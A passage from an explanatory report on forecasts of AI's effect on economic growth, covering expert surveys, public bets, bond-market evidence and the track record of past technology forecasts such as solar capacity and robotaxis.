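- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and taxis without drivers can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid progress: AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory.

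They then forecast economic growth, both overall and assuming each scenario. The table combines the two groups of AI experts, and its growth figures are median forecasts of average US growth from 2045 to 2049.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth, overall forecast | Yearly growth, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
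| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Their median forecast for growth around 2050, even with rapid progress, was below the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. Their most common explanation was that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

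The forecast of 3.5% growth implies very slow adoption of AI. If the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, then AI has to supply the other 1.5 percentage points. In the simple model of free tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it could do so by taking over about 14% of all tasks in 20 years. The true share would be somewhat higher, because economists also expect fewer people to work. But it would still be a small part of the tasks AI could do in a scenario where it beats people at most tasks by 2030.

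Only about 3% of the experts Karger's team contacted finished the survey, so its medians may not represent experts in general. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, which the team thinks may have pulled forecasts towards it. The medians also omit a lot of uncertainty. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist put a 10% chance on growth of 7% or more around 2050, and the median AI expert put a 10% chance on 9.3% or more.

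A few respondents expected far faster growth. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% chance and predicted growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) concludes that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, rather than about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this claim and reached the opposite conclusion.

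The researchers asked economists for a low, middle and high forecast of growth, both overall and assuming rapid progress. From these they inferred what each economist expected under slow or moderate progress. They then pooled the forecasts and divided the variance, a measure of their spread, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth around 2030 | Growth around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
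| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts comes from their uncertainty about their own forecasts. Of the part that comes from disagreement between economists, about 98% is over growth within a scenario and only 2% is over which scenario will happen.

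However, the last row is tiny partly because economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth much, so disagreeing about how likely it is barely changes their forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of about 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress added one percentage point to growth, economists who gave it 7% and 20% chances would differ by only 0.13 points in their overall forecasts. If it added 20 points, they would differ by 2.6 points.

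The second row also includes disagreement about growth under slow and moderate progress, some of which has little to do with AI. Karger's team adds that two economists may have imagined different AI systems when reading the same scenario. The results are therefore good evidence that disagreement among economists isn't mainly about the speed of AI progress, but weaker evidence about why economists disagree with AI insiders.

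Some evidence suggests that economists and insiders disagree about both how capable AI will become and how much a given level of capability would raise growth. Under the same scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% and economists 3.5%, so beliefs about AI's abilities can't easily explain that gap. But Sacher and colleagues found that such beliefs explained much of the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. The most bullish insiders may also expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario, which the survey would not capture.

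### Why fourteen forecasts are not fourteen opinions

Cunningham also lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to growth. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year. The other two are 18%, from Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation within 20 years, and 30%, from Epoch AI's GATE model.

The two highest figures follow from a model's assumptions, and its builders may not expect them to come true. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, said he did not predict that US growth would average 30% over the next ten years. He expected such growth to come later, and he thought the model might be wrong.

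Because the low estimates share methods and assumptions, they support one another less than the same number of independent estimates would. Economists at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe. The IMF's version uses nearly the same inputs as his, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model also assumes that only 23% of exposed tasks will be profitable to automate. If that figure is far too low, every estimate that uses it will be too low.

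The same is true of some estimates in the middle. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, partly because Goldman Sachs had estimated about that much. Averaging all 14 figures would count a few assumptions several times, and the two scenarios of near-total automation would dominate the result.

### Why debate did not bring agreement

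In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, but lowered it to 2.5% by the end. AI experts stayed at 25%. The expert figure may depend on very few people, since a breakdown of answers to a related question about AI includes only five AI specialists.

Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked against outcomes soon enough to reward the forecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the institute instead used "reciprocal scoring" for long-run questions, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The institute also awarded prizes for good written reasons, and participants revised their forecasts in teams over four stages. However, the scoring could reward people for guessing the consensus even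 when they privately disagreed with it.

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The two sides did not converge, even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks and the median worried participant spent 31. This makes it less likely that the tournament's participants just needed more time to agree, although this debate was about catastrophe rather than growth.

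Asterisk suggests that the two sides disagree because they started with different beliefs and the arguments are too weak to overcome that difference. They can still disagree even if everyone responds to an argument in the same way, for example by doubling the odds they give to 15% growth.

| Starting belief | Starting odds | Odds after the argument | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1 to 39 | 2 to 39 | 4.9% |
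| 25% | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

Both people become more confident, but the gap between them grows from 22.5 percentage points to 35. The argument would have to multiply the sceptic's odds by 13 to bring them from 2.5% to 25%, and few arguments about an economy that has never existed are that strong.

*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed more about near-term AI than about AI's risks. That fits Asterisk's explanation that participants started with different beliefs, because people share more evidence about the near future. But it doesn't explain why the superforecasters became more sceptical while the experts didn't change their views. The superforecasters may have found the experts' case weaker than they expected, or moved towards their teammates' views.

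It is also unclear whose starting belief is better. Superforecasters earned that title mainly on short-run questions about world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had recently underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts had. That is a reason to trust them less on AI capabilities, but it is only weak evidence about their judgement of economic growth.

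### How the question changes the date

In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task 56 years before they could do every occupation. In earlier rounds, the researchers asked each question of a different, randomly chosen group, so nobody had to reconcile the two answers. They also asked the occupation group about particular jobs first, and had them name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may have led them to give later dates.

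The tournament and a later survey show another large effect of wording. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. In the later survey, which defined AGI differently, superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070, even though the deadline was 20 years later. They gave "transformative AI" a 3.8% chance by 2070. The later survey had more respondents, so some of the difference could come from who answered.

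Even when a survey question is clearly defined, reporting the median date without its condition can make forecasters look more confident than they were. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed experts about AI that could outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050. Someone who held both views would give it about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of 80%.

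All of these questions are about capability, not adoption. A survey date used in a growth model should come from the question closest to the model's input. A model that depends on the share of tasks AI can do needs the date for tasks, not the date for occupations.

### The bet on 15% growth

The August 2026 wager on US growth avoids most of these wording problems. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* defines success as any quarter up to the end of 2033 in which real US output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. If output fell by 10% in a recession and then rose by 16%, it would be only 4% above its old peak, so the rebound wouldn't count. Only humans count as population, even if official statistics start to include AI systems.

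| Expects 15% growth | Stake | Does not | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

Each dollar on the fast-growth side can win four. If *p* is the probability of 15% growth, the expected gain on that dollar is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

This is zero when *p* is 20%. So someone who cares only about expected winnings should take the fast-growth side if they think the chance is above 20%, and the other side if they think it is below.

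But the 20% isn't necessarily anyone's estimate. MacAskill might think the chance is 25% or 90%. Moll considers such growth extremely unlikely, but someone who put the chance at 15% could have taken his side of the bet. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine.

The break-even probability also changes if the winner values extra money less. The stakes rise with consumer prices, which protects the bettors from inflation, but an extra dollar matters less to someone who has become rich. If explosive growth made a fast-growth bettor twice as rich, and this halved the value to them of each extra dollar, they would need to think their chance of winning was above 33%. If they became only 15% richer, the threshold would be 22%, so this problem is probably small unless their investments do far better than the economy.

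Bettors may also doubt that they will get paid. The agreement doesn't require anyone to set money aside, so payment depends on the losers being willing and able to pay. If the fast-growth side expected to collect on only four-fifths of its wins, its threshold would rise from 20% to about 24%. Other motives could lower the threshold. A public bet draws attention to an idea, and MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

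Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet with different terms, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if either gross world product or world energy consumption rises 30% above its previous yearly peak by January 2043. The energy condition is useful because, as Trammell argues, GDP could fail to reflect a huge rise in physical production.

Caplan describes another wager in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy by the end of 2044, and Caplan wins $1,000 if it doesn't. The break-even chance is one in six, which is lower than the 20% in the 2026 bet even though that bet has an earlier deadline. The two figures are still consistent, because they only limit what each side believes. A handful of bettors also can't represent a market, in which many people could trade until the price settled.

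### Interest rates and the expectation of becoming rich

Bond markets involve far more money than bets on AI. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term interest rates would rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy. Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many people expected this, borrowers would have to offer higher real (after-inflation) interest rates to attract savings.

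A standard formula for the real interest rate is

*r* = ρ + γ*g* + δ

Here ρ is impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. The last term, δ, is the yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. A higher risk also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. Low rates would therefore be evidence that investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction.

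Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and δ is zero. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expects 2% growth for ten years and then 10% for the next 20, growth averages 7.3% and the 30-year rate is 8.3%. A bond paying $1,000 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, would be worth about $410 today at the lower rate and $90 at the higher one. An investor who became certain of fast growth before others did could make a large profit by betting against such bonds.

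Most investors aren't certain, though, and the rate rises much less when they think fast growth is merely possible. The next table uses the same two growth paths and shows the rate calculated from the average value of the $1,000 promise.

| Chance investors give to fast growth | Value of the promise today | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $410 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $346 | 3.6% |
| 50% | $250 | 4.7% |
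| 80% | $154 | 6.4% |
| 100% | $90 | 8.3% |

In late 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5%. In this model, that is strong evidence that investors weren't nearly certain of 10% growth in the 2030s and 2040s. But a 20% chance of such growth would raise the yield by only 0.6 percentage points, which would be hard to notice. The same bonds yielded slightly less than zero in 2021, and the rise since then had several likely causes besides AI, including government borrowing and central banks' fight against inflation.

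The argument by Chow and his co-authors also assumes that the people who save expect to share in the growth. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, wages fall by about 85%. Workers who expected that would want to save more, which would push interest rates down. Owners of capital would become much richer and might save less, which would push them up. The owners' response could matter more than the workers' because they hold most of the savings, but the effect on rates would still be smaller than the formula predicts for an economy where everyone gains.

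Uncertainty has a similar effect. People who think AI could make them either rich or unemployed may save as a precaution. New products would also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. If AI could provide something people badly want, such as a longer life, they might keep saving for it even while expecting to become rich.

Markets may also be wrong. Betting against 30-year bonds is risky for a fund whose clients can withdraw their money after one bad year. A trader could be right about growth in 2040 but lose money for a decade first. Still, someone confident that markets are wrong can act on that belief cheaply by taking out a long-term fixed-rate loan and spending or investing the money now. If few people who expect explosive growth soon do this, the rest may be less confident than they sound, or may expect AI companies' shares to be a better investment.

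### How markets react to new AI models

If investors thought each new AI model brought explosive growth closer, long-term interest rates should jump when a company released a surprisingly good one. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), using major releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks.

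In their model, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or came to consider extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, less likely. Someone expecting a takeoff would predict the opposite. But prices react only to surprises, so a very capable model could lower yields if investors had expected an even better one. There were also few major releases in the two years, and other economic news affects bond yields in the weeks after each.

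Companies' investment plans suggest more optimism than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer expectations from the capital spending of five large technology companies, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026. Their model can explain this rise only with a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They then consider scenarios in which another boom of that size has a 50% chance of happening in each of 2028 and 2029, which implies a 75% chance of at least one. They chose the 50% to produce a range of outcomes like those in industry forecasts, and it can't be inferred from the spending itself.

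The spending could also be profitable without explosive growth. To recover $755 billion over five years and earn 15% a year on it, the companies would need about $225 billion a year after running costs, or 0.75% of US GDP. If they spent as much every year, they would need a total that rose to about $1.1 trillion a year, or nearly 4% of GDP. Some of that would come from customers abroad and some from other companies' profits. Investors who expect AI to take over a large share of existing business could therefore justify the spending even if they agreed with the median economist about growth.

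## How earlier forecasts of technological change turned out

Surveys, bets and market prices show what people expect from AI, but not how often such expectations come true. Older forecasts of technology give some idea, because we can now check them. Researchers have applied the same forecasting rule to many technologies and counted all of its errors. This is better evidence than famous failures alone, since people mostly remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong.

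### Simple rules tested on past prices

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules for forecasting a technology's cost, using cost and production data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. The researchers fitted each rule to the data up to a given year, compared its forecasts with what happened next, and repeated this for different years. Two of the rules were the general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and Wright's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles.

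Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Their forecasts are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years, a cost that falls by 20% with each doubling also falls by 20% every three years. Averaging their forecasts doesn't help much, either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that they usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

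A rule from William Nordhaus, which combines both laws, did so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their main comparison. It had fitted past data well, but its forecasts missed by large and inconsistent amounts. A good fit to history is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast. Few of the growth models that predict an economic explosion have been tested this way, though Hanson tested his on data up to 1900.

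### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly Moore's law forecasts should go wrong. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by an average amount each year, plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. If a forecaster estimates the average from *m* years of data and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is proportional to

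τ + τ²/*m*

The τ term comes from new shocks, one for each year of the forecast. The τ²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend. It grows faster because the same mistake is repeated every year. For a forecast five years ahead (τ = 5) from ten years of data (*m* = 10), the sum is 5 + 25/10 = 7.5. For a forecast one year ahead, it is 1.1. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 2.6 times as large at five years as at one.

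| Years ahead, from ten years of data | From new shocks | From misjudging the trend | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.3 times |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 7.4 times |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts of 53 technologies. Errors grew with the number of years ahead being forecast, roughly as predicted, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another.

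Farmer and Lafond's results also give a rough idea of how wrong a forecast date could be. Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, and the typical random variation in a year was about three-quarters as large as the average yearly improvement. Someone who uses ten years of data to forecast a milestone five years away should therefore expect to be wrong by about two years, or three after allowing for the larger errors they observed.

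For AI, even three years is probably too optimistic, because none of the 53 technologies improved as fast as AI time horizons have, and AI forecasters rarely know exactly how much improvement a milestone requires. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to leave out.

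### Solar power

Solar power is probably the best-documented case of forecasters underestimating how fast a technology would spread. According to Energy Bulletin, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected in 2000 that the world would have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2020. The actual total was over 700 gigawatts.

The IEA updated its starting point as installations grew, but it kept projecting little or no further growth.

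| Year of projection | Solar capacity added each year, as projected |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Below the 2013 level until at least 2035 |
| 2018 | Falling to 90 GW by 2035 |
| 2022 (scenario for net-zero emissions by 2050) | Highest in 2040, at 657 GW |
| 2026 | About 600 GW on average from 2026 to 2031 |

The description of the 2015 projection comes from a critic, the Energy Watch Group, in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The 2018 figure comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW of solar capacity in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), nearly seven times what the 2018 outlook projected for 2035.

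The IEA's main scenario assumed that governments would roughly keep their existing policies, so it was not exactly a forecast. But energy researcher Jonathan Koomey thinks this assumption doesn't explain the flat line. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency’s World Energy Outlook*, he points out that if policy had caused the earlier growth, keeping the same policies should have allowed it to continue. He suspects that the IEA's model may contain arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid can take.

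The projections also seem to ignore Wright's law. Koomey estimates that solar panels become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world had added 100 GW a year for 20 years to the roughly 500 GW it had in 2018, the total would have doubled 2.3 times and panels would have become 40–50% cheaper. Buyers would presumably have wanted more panels at those prices. Constant yearly additions make total capacity grow in a straight line. Most people in the laboratory experiments expected savings to grow that way too, but the straight line here probably came from the model rather than from intuition.

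The IEA has often revised its forecasts upwards, and Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* describes one such revision. But the IEA's latest forecast is flat again, with 3,600 GW of new solar capacity over six years (Solarserver, *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt*, 2026).

It could be right this time. PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026) puts growth in 2025 at only about 12%, even with Chinese developers rushing to finish projects before a change in the rules. In pv magazine, the energy researchers Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer expect additions to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 at the latest, which would take growth of about 11% a year from 2025. They favour an energy system that runs mainly on solar power, so they may be too optimistic. Forecasts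 of when growth will stop have been wrong for 20 years, which is a good reason to ask what would stop it but doesn't make it less likely to stop eventually.

### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Forecasters made a similar mistake about spending on AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, they estimated how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost in 2024, 2030 and 2050. According to an analysis by the institute and Rose Hadshar, superforecasters' estimates implied that this spending would grow by about 6–11% a year, and experts' estimates implied 6–20%.

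The computation used in the largest training runs rose about 25-fold in the 2.3 years between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computation by the end, spending must have risen about 12-fold, or roughly tripled every year. Growth of 20% a year would have raised spending by only half.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because the forecasts are for average growth up to 2050, and spending can't triple every year for that long. Starting from $60 million, it would exceed world output in about 13 years. But the superforecasters' answers also look too low in dollar terms. Growth of 11% a year from their median of $35 million in 2024 would reach about $530 million by 2050. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run cost about $60 million in 2023, so a 12-fold rise would have taken the cost past the 2050 figure by mid-2025.

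The forecasters had sensible reasons for expecting a slowdown. Some noticed that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce spending, thought developers were running out of text to train on, or doubted larger models would make enough money. The tournament closed at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave investors a much better reason to spend. Aschenbrenner, who wrote after ChatGPT's release and assumed that the trend in computing power would continue, came much closer.

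Errors like these can move a forecast date by decades. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses trends in spending, chips and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Its median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the tournament experts' figures for spending and algorithms, and 2065 with the superforecasters' figures. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input.

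However, the superforecasters' spending forecasts don't explain most of their scepticism. Even with their inputs, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When a later survey defined transformative AI as economic growth above 15%, they put the chance below 4%. They must also have doubted the model, or doubted that such AI would make the economy grow that fast. Correcting their spending forecasts might therefore change their growth forecasts very little.

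Experts have also underestimated AI on at least one test of ability. Their median forecast for a hard coding benchmark was a score of 14%, but a model has since scored 33%.

### Forecasts of AI that were too high

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than 60 years later, they still can't. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 39 years after that prediction.

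Simon had no long series of data to extend, so he was guessing both how far machines had to go and how fast they would progress. He was also partly wrong about what mastering chess would imply. When computers mastered it, they still could not do most other work, so even an accurate forecast about chess would have been little help in predicting when machines could do every job.

Driverless cars are a more recent example. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, a rival, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but Tesla didn't start a robotaxi service until 2025, when it began a small one in Austin with an employee in each car. Musk was roughly right about when cars could drive themselves somewhere, but much too optimistic about how soon they would do so at scale. A company whose cars can handle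 Phoenix still has to adapt them to other cities, prepare them for rare events, and persuade regulators that they are safe.

Short-term predictions about AI have often been too high as well. On the forum LessWrong, the user jessicata graded 11 predictions about 2025. Eight were too high, one was too low, one was partly right and one was correct. For example, one person predicted that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of the year. The best score was 37.2%.

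As jessicata points out, people who expect impressive progress soon are more likely to make a notable prediction about it, so this doesn't mean that most people overestimate AI. Grading predictions also takes judgement. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marks this as false in the relevant sense, while a commenter thinks he may have meant lines of code. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its own approved code, but only in May 2026.

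Forecasts that extend a measured trend may be more accurate. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser expected models to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. A model released in February 2026 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, meaning it had an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert that long. An employer who needs dependable work might still consider his forecast wrong.

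In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When they later graded the early part of the scenario, they judged that progress had been slower than it predicted. A slower pace delays later events more than earlier ones. If AI progressed two-thirds as fast as the scenario assumed, an event due after 30 months, in October 2027, would take 45 months and arrive in January 2029.

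But progress could fall behind the scenario without contradicting its authors' forecast. According to jessicata, their rough median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2028. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project was again predicting an intelligence explosion in 2027. It is too early to say whether the slower pace implied by the grading or the newer forecast will be closer.

### Forecasts of economic effect

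The forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, are a useful test because he predicted both fast progress in computing and fast economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) traces his clearest growth figure to a January 2001 essay, in which he argued that the economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. He avoided such figures in his better-known 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. US growth exceeded 3.5% in only two years between 2002 and 2024, and one of them was 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but the deepest one since the 1930s came a few years later.

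Computers did become vastly more powerful, as he expected. In 2024 he argued that GDP misses most of the benefit because many digital products are free. He estimates that Americans' time on social media is worth over $1 trillion a year to them, compared with about $36 billion of advertising revenue that counts towards GDP. But $1 trillion was only about 5% of US GDP at the time. Even if his estimate is right, spreading that amount over the 15 years or so in which social media became popular would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, far too little to raise it from 2% to 3.5%.

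Forecasts about individual markets have erred in both directions. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) reviewed 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005 and expected to have a profound effect on the economy soon. Seven were too vague to check. Of the other 33, only four had yearly sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 21 had sales below $1 billion. The magazine also missed smartphones, with sales of $400 billion, and cloud computing, with $175 billion. Funk thinks its editors paid too much attention to university science. But he chose the missed technologies in hindsight, so they aren't evidence that anyone else would have picked them in 2003.

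The technical forecasts that were too low were mostly about things already growing quickly, such as solar installations or spending on training AI models, that forecasters expected to stop growing. Those that were too high were mostly about machines that could fully replace a person, which nobody had a good way to measure. Forecasts that national economies would grow faster have so far been too high, even when the technology improved as expected.

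The IEA's record also shows that a surprise in technology need not lead to a large surprise in the economy. Lopez and his co-authors found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, even though it badly underestimated solar power. Solar panels mostly supplied energy that people would otherwise have got from other sources, and they still produce only a little over 8% of the world's electricity.

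Several more economic forecasts can soon be checked. Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon expects US growth to exceed 5% in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020. Quarterly growth at an annual rate of 10% would fall outside the model's 99% range, but 5% would not. So if Roon is right, that alone would be little evidence that AI had changed how fast the economy grows.

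### Testing Amara's saying

The forecasts above only partly support a saying attributed to Roy Amara, an American futurist, that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. People often use the saying to argue that AI will disappoint for a few years and then transform the economy.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
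| Spending on the largest AI training run | 2–3 | Far too low |
| Tesla robotaxis | 1 | Far too high |
| Pace of progress in *AI 2027* | About 1 | Too high |
| World solar capacity, from 2000 | 20 | Far too low |
| Machines able to do any human work | 20 | Far too high |
| Kurzweil's economic growth | 1–23 | Too high |
| Costs of 53 technologies, extending past trends | Up to 11 | No clear bias |
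| The same | 12–20 | Progress slightly slower than forecast |

Robotaxis and *AI 2027* fit the first half of Amara's saying, and solar power fits the second. But the tournament's forecasts were far too low after only two or three years, and Simon's was far too high after twenty. The largest test supports neither half, although it tests a statistical rule and Amara was talking about people. These cases are not a random sample, so counting how many fit would prove little.

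Of *Technology Review*'s choices, natural language processing probably makes the best case for Amara, because it looked like a poor prediction after 14 years but a very good one after 25. The magazine picked the field, which later produced chatbots, in 2001. By about 2015 its sales were still only $1–5 billion a year, so Funk had good reason not to count it as a major success. Ten years later, the AI industry had revenue of about $50 billion a year, and most of it was based on language models.

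However, people who quote Amara tend to pick technologies that succeeded, which makes long-run underestimates look more common than they are. We know about the 25-year success because language models eventually worked. Physicists first considered nuclear fusion as a power source in the 1920s, and it has still not produced commercial electricity. Experts also underestimated the cost of US nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades, according to Farmer and Lafond.

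The saying also doesn't specify when the short run ends. A supporter of Simon could have used it in 1985 to explain why the machines he predicted were late, and again in 2005. It can't help anyone judge whether AI will transform the economy in 2035 or in 2080, because it is compatible with both.
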